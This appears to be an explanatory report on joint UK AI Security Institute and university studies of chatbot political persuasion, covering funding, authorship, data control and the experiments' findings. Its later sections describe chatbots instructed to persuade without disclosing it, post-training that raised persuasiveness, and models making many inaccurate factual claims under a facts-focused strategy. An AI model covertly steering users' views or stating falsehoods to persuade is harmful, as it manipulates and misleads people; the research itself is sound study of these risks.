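# Government and university co-authorship of large AI social-science studies

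## What the arrangement is and the terms needed to follow it

Since late 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, has run very large experiments on how chatbots change what people believe and do, and has published them with university researchers. One of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Five of its ten authors worked for the institute, and two of those five were also affiliated with Oxford. The other five held posts only at universities (Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Cornell). A joint study is a paper with authors from both the institute and universities, and someone who belongs to the institute and a university at the same time has a joint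 affiliation.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed organisation that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada were among those that followed. In the British institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to test new AI systems, do fundamental safety research and make the results available to the world. The institute, which calls itself AISI in its own documents, was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when a reorganisation set out in *Machinery of Government changes* moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister.

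Much of the institute's work is technical, such as testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The social-science experiments come from its Human Influence team. AISI's 2026 *Research Assistant* advertisement lists persuasion, manipulation, deception, advice-giving and emotional relationships between people and AI among the team's subjects.

### What each side brings

The institute mostly contributes scale. AISI's website lists £66 million of funding a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and access to leading models before companies release them. These resources support all of the institute's work, and human influence is one of six risk areas in AISI's *Our Research Agenda*.

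Recruiting participants is itself a large expense. In January 2025 DSIT signed a one-year contract with Prolific, a company that recruits paid volunteers for online studies. The order form, DSIT's *Platform and Recruitment Support* (2025), put the expected charges at £1 million. By May DSIT had raised the value to £1.4 million because, it said, it could not move studies to another supplier partway through. In August DSIT awarded Prolific a further contract worth £5 million. The award notice (DSIT, 2025) describes plans for 20 to 40 "human impacts studies", most with about 1,000 participants but possibly as many as 25,000, and some 20 smaller studies of "human uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with AI help.

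The experiments need computing power and engineers because they involve more than chatting with a commercial product. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text. Researchers studying what makes a model persuasive may want to alter it by post-training, which is training done after the initial training to shape how the model behaves. Post-training takes specialised processors, and the experiments also need engineers who can keep tens of thousands of live conversations running. Hackenburg and colleagues used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol operates and the government pays for.

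Universities bring researchers who have spent years designing survey experiments and who know what the editors of leading journals expect. David Rand of MIT and Cornell, one of the *Science* paper's two senior authors, had published an earlier chatbot experiment in the same journal in 2024. Universities also bring their own ethics committees, and those at the Oxford Internet Institute and MIT approved the research, as did a research assurance board inside the government institute. The universities' independence may matter more than either. A minister cannot dismiss a professor at Stanford, and a sceptical reader may give that some weight when the subject is political persuasion and the funder is a government.

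Government and university roles overlap. According to the paper's list of contributions, a Stanford researcher helped train the models and an MIT researcher helped host them. The state did not provide all the money either, as the Leverhulme Trust, a charity, supported Ben Tappin of the LSE with a fellowship.

### Co-authors, grant holders, contractors and advisers

Governments have long paid universities for research without putting officials' names on the papers. They usually do this through a grant, which the University of Cambridge (2020) defines as a type of contract, with terms and conditions, that results from a formal application. A researcher might apply for £200,000 to study chatbots and loneliness, receive it, and report back two years later.

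In commissioned research, the government decides what it needs and buys it. OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a table from an office of the US Department of Energy, compares grants with contracts. Under a grant, the applicant defines the scope of the work, the funder encourages publication and the recipient owns the intellectual property. Under a contract, the government describes the work and may restrict publication. British rules differ in detail, but Welsh Government's *Grant Funding or Procurement?* makes a similar distinction between supporting an outside body and acquiring a service. The institute uses both grants and contracts. It has a grant budget of more than £15 million, and DSIT has awarded a £5 million contract for research and evaluations to support "key decision-makers" on AI security.

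Advisers have a lighter role. They comment on a plan or a draft, and the authors thank them at the end.

Co-authorship differs from all of these because the government's own staff do part of the research and sign the result. The most widely used definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet every one:

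- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically;
- approving the final version;
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy.

Obtaining the funding does not make anyone an author under these rules, and neither does serving as a scientific adviser.

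Large teams strain the definition. An engineer who kept the servers running may be unable to defend the statistics. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has publicised a looser standard for such teams, under which all authors answer for their own part and at least some take responsibility for the whole. That seems closer to how the joint studies work. In the *Science* paper's list of contributions, seven of the ten authors wrote or reviewed the text. The remaining three, whose only post was at the institute, appear under model training, model hosting and project support. (Such lists are often incomplete, so they may have reviewed drafts as well.)

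### How a survey experiment works

Most of the terms in these studies come from the survey experiment, an online survey in which researchers give people different treatments and compare their answers. Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support free bus travel for the under-25s. It recruits 1,000 adults, and a computer gives each an equal chance of being put in either of two groups, a step called random assignment. One group talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for free buses. The other, called the control group, has no persuasive conversation. Random assignment spreads keen bus passengers, students and taxpayers about evenly across the two groups, so any difference in their answers afterwards must be due to the chatbot or to chance.

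Everyone then rates their agreement with free bus travel from 0 to 100. If the people who talked to the chatbot average 56 and the control group averages 50, the treatment effect is 6 percentage points (6pp), where a percentage point is one point on that scale. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so the effect doesn't mean that six people in every hundred changed their minds. A second chatbot with an effect of 9pp can correctly be described as either 3pp or 50 per cent more persuasive than the first, though the relative figure sounds much bigger.

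With 500 people on each side, chance can shift the result by a few points. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. Here the 95 per cent interval might run from 3pp to 9pp. If the team repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. Some of the joint studies report a Bayesian version, which can be read more directly as a range with a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, provided the statistical model is sound.

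The sample sizes needed to narrow these intervals explain much of the appeal of a government partner. Increasing the sample tenfold, to 5,000 people on each side, would make the interval only about three times narrower, at roughly 5pp to 7pp. Telling apart two chatbots whose true effects differ by 1pp takes even more people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a team needs close to 10,000 people per chatbot for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, though it needs fewer if it also asks for everyone's opinion beforehand and adjusts for it. At a hypothetical £3 per person, the comparison with 10,000 people per chatbot would cost £60,000, and a study of persuasion may need dozens of comparisons.

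The people come from a participant panel, a company's pool of paid volunteers such as Prolific's. The bus team might post a 15-minute study at £2.50 and take the first 1,000 eligible adults to sign up. They are not a random sample of the public. One volunteer may also take part several times, so 1,000 sets of answers could come from 700 people. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by Gausen, an institute researcher, puts the team's total at nearly 100,000 participants, which may count some people more than once.

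Two further safeguards are preregistration and peer review. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. If the bus team registers "agreement straight after the conversation" as its main measure, finds nothing, and then announces a striking effect on women over 60 measured a week after the conversation, readers can check the plan and see that the team hadn't planned the second analysis. Peer review takes place after the study is written up, when a journal's editor sends the manuscript to independent specialists before deciding whether to publish. A reviewer might ask the bus team to show that its result holds after accounting for people who quit halfway. Reviewers seldom rerun a study, though, and depend heavily on what the authors give them.

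### Questions, data and reputations

When government staff and professors co-author a publicly funded paper, three questions remain open: who chooses what to study, who holds the data and may share them, and whose reputation suffers if the study is wrong or people distrust it.

The institute has described two different ways of choosing topics. *Academic Engagement*, an AISI page for technical safety researchers that predates the change of name, describes a process in which the two sides refine ideas together until they reach a topic of mutual interest. In its research agenda, AISI sets priorities by the severity of a risk, the threat to national security and whether a government-backed body is best placed to act, and it may add topics in light of government priorities. Both accounts can be true. Officials might decide that persuasion is worth studying, and a professor might then decide to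 compare storytelling with statistics. It is harder for outsiders to see which studies nobody proposed, for example one on how far a government's own chatbots sway citizens. The published agenda cannot settle this, because the institute says the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing all its methods and objectives.

Every conversation leaves a transcript, the full text of what the participant and the chatbot wrote. Authors usually release replication data, the data and code that let others reproduce a paper's reported results. For the bus experiment, this might be a table with one row per person, showing the treatment and the two ratings. Anyone could use the table to recalculate the 6pp result, but they would need the transcripts to check whether the chatbot had invented its figures on bus fares. Hackenburg and colleagues released aggregated data and analysis code but withheld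 the raw conversation logs, citing privacy.

Legal ownership of such material is separate from practical control over it. In data-protection law, a "controller" is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, a role that carries duties but does not confer ownership. Under the January 2025 contract, DSIT and Prolific each expected to act as an independent controller. DSIT may refer to participants only by their Prolific ID, a random string of letters and numbers, and may not try to identify them. Universities are not parties to that contract, so any access their researchers have to the transcripts presumably rests on other agreements or on goodwill. Practical control lies with whoever runs the server, issues the passwords and must approve a release. A professor could have a valid legal claim to a dataset on a government machine and still be unable to share it if the official in charge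 declines to copy the file.

A byline does not fully show who employs each author. Some people join the institute on secondment, meaning that another employer lends them to it, so "AI Security Institute" under a name does not always show who pays the salary. In the *Science* paper, the only institute staff listed as conceiving and designing the study were the two with a joint affiliation, which makes it difficult to separate the government's contribution from Oxford's. Press offices also described the study in different ways. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* called all the authors "academics", including those from the institute. In *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) presented a "joint study", while AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* introduced it as "AISI's study", carried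 out with colleagues elsewhere.

All of them were sharing credit for a success, and blame for a failure might divide differently. A professor whose study fails loses standing with the colleagues who decide on posts and grants, and the failure stays on their record for the rest of their career. The institute depends on the confidence of ministers, who fund it, and of AI companies, which give it early access to their models. Its employees also work under the Civil Service Code, which requires them to be impartial, so an accusation of political bias in a persuasion study would hurt them in a way it would not hurt an academic. The *Science* paper named DSIT as a funder, listed every affiliation and declared no competing interests. Some readers will think that working for the funder is itself an interest, but they can at least see on the first page which authors worked for it.

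## How university persuasion researchers came to work inside government, 2023 to 2024

The institute's persuasion research grew out of two experiments that Oxford researchers led and published in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Both tested short political messages written by language models. Neither paper has an author from the institute, although the institute helped fund the second experiment.

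### Two experiments on short political messages

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether a model persuades people better when it is given information about them. Microtargeting means tailoring a political message to its recipient. Kobi Hackenburg was a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, where Helen Margetts is a professor. In July 2023 they had GPT-4, then the best publicly available model, write messages of about 200 words while each participant waited.

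The 8,587 participants were Americans from Prolific's panel. Each first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. A computer then gave 64 per cent of them a message tailored to one to nine of those facts, and 10 per cent a message tailored to incorrect facts. Another 16 per cent read a generic message, which GPT-4 wrote without any information about them, and the rest read nothing. The messages argued for one of four positions, and the effects below are in percentage points relative to people who read nothing.

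| Issue | Generic message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, by a margin that chance could easily produce. A rough calculation from the reported p-value puts the true effect of tailoring between a loss of 3.6pp and a gain of just under 1pp. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage on these four issues and weaker evidence against a small one. On China and NATO, the generic message did clearly better. Each additional fact known added an estimated 0.13pp, which is also compatible with no effect.

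Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 might have only a crude idea of what older religious Democrats, for example, believe, and so wrote to a stereotype. Margetts said in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the result went some way towards challenging the "grand claims" of technology executives about personalised persuasion. Teeny and Matz warned against reading the result as proof that AI cannot personalise persuasion, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one style of instruction, and they expected later experiments to find effects that theirs had missed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University in Utah independently got a similar result. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic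 message.

The second PNAS experiment tested how a model's size affects its persuasiveness. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models. Twenty-two were models that anybody could download, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that researchers usually count to measure its size. The team gave these 22 the same light post-training, on 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in the companies' own post-training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time.

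Between 9 April and 17 May 2024, 25,982 American adults recruited through Prolific gave their opinion on one of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Before answering, 75 per cent read a message by one of the models, 5 per cent read one by a human author and 20 per cent read nothing. A message from a model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.07 to 7.48). No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human ones.

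Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 percentage points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's size, so multiplying the size by ten adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10). That gain takes 9 billion more parameters for a model with 1 billion, but 900 billion more for a model with 100 billion, which is why the paper's title refers to diminishing returns.

The team also suggested that persuasiveness might soon reach an effective ceiling. A logarithm keeps rising, though more and more slowly, so this claim needed other support. Some came from comparing different curves, an analysis the team had not preregistered. The best-fitting curve flattens out, and it implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than 1pp. The preregistered logarithmic line implied about 2.9pp for the same step, and a third curve, a power law, allowed for gains of as much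 as 5pp from much larger models. When the team used each curve to predict the persuasiveness of models left out of the fitting, the average errors were very close, at 1.40, 1.47 and 1.51. The data therefore made a nearby ceiling plausible but could not establish it.

The team's other evidence concerned "task completion", or whether a message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The smallest models often failed at this. After the team adjusted for it, model size was no longer a statistically significant predictor of persuasiveness. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. The team warned that this explanation was tentative, because they had not assigned task completion at random and something else that varies with size could be responsible.

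Neither experiment included a conversation. Participants read one text, could not reply to it, and gave their opinion straight afterwards. Nobody had trained the models to persuade, so the results could not show how far a determined developer might get. Both papers named dialogue as a subject for future research, and the second added training aimed at persuasion. The answer on size changed when the setting did: in the conversations they ran for the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.59pp for every tenfold increase in scale, with no flattening built into the estimate, and found that post-training could matter more. (They measured scale by the computation used in training, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.9pp above.)

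### Who paid for the second experiment

The PNAS paper on model size looks like an ordinary academic collaboration between researchers at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the LSE, Bocconi University in Milan and Meedan, a non-profit technology organisation. The preprint, posted before peer review, gives more detail about the funding. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) acknowledged support from the UK AI Safety Institute, the Turing Institute and a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder. They gave no amounts. They also used Baskerville, a national supercomputer funded by the same research council, and thanked Prolific for its help.

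The government had therefore funded this kind of research before its own staff co-authored any. According to the list of contributions, Hackenburg conceived the study alone and designed it with Ben Tappin and Paul Röttger. Four of the academics obtained the funding and computing time. The list includes nobody from the institute, but the authors thanked Christopher Summerfield, among others, for comments. He had become one of the institute's research directors five months earlier. In June 2024 the institute part-funded the work and one of its directors advised on it informally. Three of the six authors, Hackenburg, Tappin and Margetts, then worked with Summerfield on the *Science* paper, in which the institute had a much larger role.

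That history weakens one argument for the arrangement, that only a government can run persuasion experiments on this scale. An academic team had already recruited nearly 26,000 people and trained 22 models, though it used public money and its treatments were much simpler than a live conversation.

### Persuasion in the institute's founding remit

The government had listed persuasion as a risk before either PNAS paper appeared. The AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 as the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced that April and given £100 million. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government listed persuasion under two headings. "Human persuasion" is listed with cybercrime and weapons among the abilities that malicious people might exploit, and "manipulation and persuasion" is listed under societal impacts, with psychological effects and trust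 in institutions.

The two headings lead to different research. Someone worried about hostile propaganda would test how persuasive a skilled operator can make a model, while someone worried about effects on society would study how ordinary chatbots influence ordinary users, including those who never asked for political advice. Both PNAS experiments fall somewhere between, since they used general-purpose models but told them to persuade.

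The government also promised that the institute would concentrate on research that others could not do or were not doing. Persuasion research did not quite fit that promise, because Hackenburg and Margetts had run their experiment months before the institute existed. The later work fits it better, since few university teams could have run conversations between specially trained models and tens of thousands of people.

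In the founding document, the government committed to continuing the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The £66 million a year listed on AISI's website is therefore conditional. Donelan (2023), the technology secretary, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide what the rules should be. It had no power to compel anyone, so it could test a company's model only if the company agreed, and it had to attract researchers who already had jobs.

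### Summerfield, Hackenburg and Kirk

In June 2023 the department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher, according to a progress report that AISI published the following spring. In February 2024 the institute's chair counted 23 technical researchers and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The institute was growing too fast to train its own specialists, so it borrowed or hired them from companies and universities. Some stayed only briefly. David Krueger, an assistant professor who had helped to set up the taskforce and the institute, returned to academia after six months.

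Summerfield's appointment mattered most for the social-science research. He is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had worked with DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, since it was a small start-up. His college, Wadham, announced the post on 23 January 2024 in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*. On 5 February, Hogarth confirmed that Summerfield would lead the work on societal impacts. Hogarth said this work included measuring how far people are affected by interacting with AI systems, which is close to the subject of the later joint studies. Summerfield kept his Oxford affiliation, and the *Science* paper lists it alongside the institute.

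Hackenburg joined the government institute while still a doctoral student. According to an Oxford Internet Institute profile, Hackenburg studied on a Clarendon scholarship, an Oxford award, and worked part-time in the online safety team at the Turing Institute. By 2026, Hackenburg was leading research on AI persuasion at the government institute while completing the Oxford doctorate and holding a visiting fellowship at the LSE, according to *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an interview published by Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation. It is unclear when the government job began. The PNAS paper of March 2025 lists only Oxford and the Turing as affiliations, but journals often list the places where authors did the work, so Hackenburg may already have joined the government institute by then.

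Hannah Rose Kirk came through the same places. According to an undated Oxford Internet Institute profile, *Hannah Rose Kirk*, she had been a data scientist in the Turing's online safety team and was in the third year of a doctorate on whose feedback should shape the behaviour of AI systems. A later profile from the same institute mentions a best-paper award for research on human preferences at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Her connection with the AI Safety Institute is harder to date. Hackenburg and colleagues thanked her alongside Summerfield in June 2024, but the acknowledgement does not show who employed her then.

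These careers help explain how the institute acquired a persuasion programme so quickly. It could bring in people who already had a research question, a tested method and co-authors. The drawback is that the institute drew heavily on one department and its neighbours. Margetts, Hackenburg and Kirk all belonged to the Oxford Internet Institute, whose ethics committee approved the research on model size and later the *Science* study. An ethics committee can review colleagues independently, but outsiders have less reason to treat its approval as an external check.

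Joint affiliation also carries different risks for senior and junior researchers. Summerfield had a chair at Oxford before he took the government post and could presumably return to it. A doctoral student needs publications to start a career, and may find it hard to protest if an employer delays a paper or withholds data that a thesis depends on.

### Participants, computers and company models

Paying participants was the most obvious cost. The 2024 study of model size paid about £8 an hour. If the survey took ten minutes, its 25,982 participants received roughly £35,000, before Prolific's fees. A half-hour session with a chatbot would triple that, and several rounds of experiments would multiply it again. With luck, an academic group can raise such a sum once. Under the government's 2025 contracts with Prolific, the institute did not have to apply for a separate grant for each study.

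Access to computing also changed, though less than the size of the new Isambard-AI machine might suggest. The academic team could train its 22 models on Baskerville because its method adjusted only a small set of added numbers and left the rest of each model alone. Persuasion training and live conversations need much more computing. The government announced Isambard-AI in September 2023 as part of the AI Research Resource, a pool of public computing for researchers, and two months later promised the institute priority access. University researchers could also use the pool, but the institute's projects could presumably go ahead of theirs, so a professor who co-authored with the institute would have had a better place in the queue than one who applied alone.

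The AI Security Institute's agreements with AI developers are the resource that would be hardest for universities to match. At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and by February 2024, Hogarth reported, the institute had begun such tests. The government had said it wanted "unhindered" evaluations and would share the results "as appropriate", which left room to keep some private. Later agreements go beyond testing. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on societal resilience. It also has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such memoranda usually record intentions and are not legally binding.

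Persuasion experiments don't always need such access. Both PNAS teams reached the commercial models through the paid service that any software developer can use, but they had limited information about them. Some researchers believed that OpenAI had altered GPT-4 during the summer of 2023. The company denied it, but Hackenburg and Margetts could not rule out that their model had changed during the experiment. In the second study, the team had to guess the sizes of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. It assumed 300 billion parameters for each, while unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 nearer 1.7 trillion.

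A government partner might be able to settle such questions by asking the company. In its research agenda, AISI mentions privileged access to the tools developers use to further train their own commercial models, which would let researchers make a company's best model more persuasive and then study it. But the company can ask the institute to keep what it shares confidential, and readers would then have to take part of the analysis on trust. The company can also stop sharing, since access is voluntary. An institute that published an embarrassing persuasion result about one developer's model would have to consider how that might affect its next request to the same company. Academics who pay for the public service risk less by publishing such a result, but they also have less access to information about the model.

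### How the institute chooses and publishes its research

The research agenda was public by 6 May 2025, when techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, described it to its members. The section on human influence covers persuasion, emotional attachment, and influence for commercial or political ends that is too subtle for the user to notice. The team studies these mainly through experiments with volunteers and also surveys public attitudes. Its first post on the institute's website, dated 25 September 2024, described a survey on whether people want AI to behave like a human.

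The agenda's plans match several of the joint studies that followed. The institute proposed to study whether people who take a chatbot's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, and what happens when people spend a long time with a system designed to seek a relationship. It also described a game in which a detective questions a player, who may be human or AI and may be lying, and tries to work out the player's gender. Most of these are psychology topics, but they concern government because of the stated worry that influence over very many people at once could cause social instability.

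Officials and academics both seem to have shaped the questions. Hackenburg was studying AI persuasion in July 2023, and ministers put it in the institute's remit that November. The agenda came out after the people who had done the earlier research were in a position to help write it. The government decided that persuasion deserved a permanent team, but much of the detail seems to have come from researchers such as Hackenburg and Summerfield, the two institute staff who helped to frame the *Science* paper.

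Grants give academics more freedom to choose their subject but less access to the institute's resources. The institute's first round supported 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. According to the University of Oxford, one grant went to Adel Bibi, an Oxford engineer, and a collaborator at the Oxford Internet Institute for work on ways to certify the safety of AI agents that operate a computer. The university describes the research as independent, but £200,000 has to cover salaries as well as participants, and it would not pay for many experiments with 25,000 people.

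The institute's agenda lists three main aims for its research: informing policymakers in Britain and allied countries, shaping international standards, and advising AI companies on their models. Journal publication is not among them, but academics usually need a published paper. Both sides can be satisfied when a result is interesting and safe to release, as with the *Science* paper. Their interests differ when a result might help a propagandist or annoy a company, because the institute can achieve all three aims with a private briefing.

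A useful guarantee for an academic partner would therefore specify how long the government may hold a manuscript for review, on what grounds it may ask for cuts, and whether the academics may publish anyway if the two sides disagree. It would also have to cover the release of data. Hackenburg and Margetts were able to decide this themselves in 2024, when they released their experimental data publicly but chose to share the targeting application's code case by case because they feared misuse.

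## The first large joint study, December 2024 to May 2025

On 4 December 2024, six months after posting their preprint on model size, Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin began a new set of persuasion experiments. Unlike before, the chatbots could reply, and institute staff were on the team. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in five months and reported them together in the *Science* paper. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The sample size later needed a correction.

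### Three linked experiments

The first experiment ran until 12 January 2025 and collected 29,560 responses. The team used 13 models to argue about ten issues in the first round of conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue about a much wider set in the second. In the second experiment (7 March to 10 April, 27,605 responses), the team used the conversations from the first to train models to be more persuasive. In the third (17 April to 9 May, 19,812 responses), the team used only commercial models, including two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart.

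The first ten issues came from polls by the British company YouGov. For the other 697, the team collected topics from YouGov's website, had GPT-4o write further positions in 15 policy areas, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. The models always argued for the position as written, for example that Britain should reduce immigration, lift the two-child cap on benefits or let police use live facial recognition in public.

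Hackenburg and colleagues describe the issues as politically balanced. That is true of the first ten, of which four lean towards Labour, four towards the Conservatives and two towards neither. But in their supplement, they class 49.4 per cent of positions in the larger set as Labour-leaning and 31.1 per cent as Conservative-leaning. The imbalance can't explain why one model was more persuasive than another, since a computer assigned the issues at random. It could still have been awkward for the institute, because Labour was in government and civil servants were running chatbots that argued more often for positions associated with Labour.

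### From the screening question to the debrief

Volunteers from Prolific's British panel first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and GPT-4 screened out anyone whose answer was incoherent. The rest read on a consent form that they might talk to an AI, then gave details such as their age, education and party. A computer then assigned each person a political position. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They also explained their view in their own words.

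In the first round, participants had a 75 per cent chance of talking to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, a 5 per cent chance of reading a persuasive message of about 200 words, and a 20 per cent chance of joining the control group. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a harmless subject, such as dogs or paper books. The computer also randomly chose the model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and whether the model would receive information about the participant. The team instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

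Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again, explained any change of mind and rated the conversation. Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent dropped out after the computer assigned them to a group. The team repeated its analyses assuming that these people had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

The debrief explained that an AI had written the messages, that the researchers were worried about political persuasion, and that participants could withdraw their answers. It named no institution, but the contact given was Hackenburg's government address at DSIT. The *Science* paper gives his Oxford address instead. The consent form may have named the institute, but the supplement doesn't reproduce the form. Reviewers at the Oxford Internet Institute, the AI Security Institute and MIT had approved the procedure.

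### Model size and post-training

The table shows seven of the models before any persuasion training. Results for the first three come from the first experiment, and the rest come from the third. The computation figures for the commercial models are outside estimates. The last column gives the share of each model's factual claims that an automated fact-checker rated accurate.

| Model | Training computation (smallest = 1) | Effect on opinion (pp) | Claims rated accurate |
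|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.24 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 5.24 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5,100 | 8.70 | 74% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 5,300 | 8.62 | 89% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 5,300 | 11.76 | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | 29,000 | 10.51 | 81% |
| Grok-3 | 64,000 | 9.05 | 69% |

Across all the models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59pp to a model's persuasive effect (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The cleanest evidence comes from ten models that anybody can download. The team gave all ten the same conversational training, so that they differed mainly in size, and the gain was 1.83pp (1.42 to 2.25). For models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.32pp, and the interval (−1.18 to 1.85) was too wide to tell whether size still matters at the top of the range.

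The paper's main conclusion is that post-training will probably matter more than size, partly because the March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.50pp in a direct comparison. The team describes this difference as larger than the gain it predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, which is 3.19pp. But doubling the ends of the interval for a tenfold increase gives a range of about 2.1 to 4.3pp for a hundredfold one, and 3.50pp is well inside that range. The data do support the weaker claim that the newer version gained more than a tenfold increase would add. Even this assumes that the two versions differ only in post-training, which the team could not check because OpenAI's methods are secret.

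The team's own training is a better test, because the researchers knew what they had changed. They tried two methods on a small and a large version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model. The first trained the model to imitate unusually persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second used another model to predict how persuasive each of several draft replies would be, and the chatbot sent the one rated highest. This added 2.32pp (1.89 to 2.75). The commercial models gained only 0.63pp from the second method, possibly because their drafts differed less from one another.

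The abstract's claim that post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%" appears to come from the small Llama model, whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97pp, a gain of about three points on a 100-point scale. This is still worrying, because post-training made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need to use a leading company's model or get around its safeguards.

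### Personalisation and factual claims

Giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods of personalisation added as much as 1 point. In some versions the model, or the system that chose its replies, received the person's age, party, ideology and stated reasons for their view. The gain is consistent with the 2024 microtargeting experiment, which was too small to detect an effect of this size.

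The persuasion strategy mattered more. Compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29pp, taking the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60pp, a 27 per cent increase. Letting the model mix strategies added 1.37pp and a debating style added 1.26pp. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think made no measurable difference. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, lowered the effect by 0.78pp, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, lowered it by 1.53pp. These results apply to chatbots and may not hold for human canvassers, who may be better at listening.

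Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to "information density", the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were so few strategies to compare.

The team randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so the explanation is less secure than the ranking of strategies. The instruction to use facts also told the model to answer misconceptions and build a logical case, either of which might persuade people. In the third experiment, models that appealed to what other people think made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with four under the plain instruction, but were 0.91pp less persuasive. However, participants who felt they had learned a lot tended to be in the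 more persuasive conditions, which supports the team's explanation without depending on a count of claims.

### The fall in accuracy

The team used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to score each for accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, and 81 per cent did. Accuracy fell when the team told models to concentrate on facts. In the third experiment, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o and from 82 to 72 per cent for GPT-4.5. Grok-3's share fell from 73 to 45 per cent, so more than half of the roughly 35 claims it made per conversation were probably wrong.

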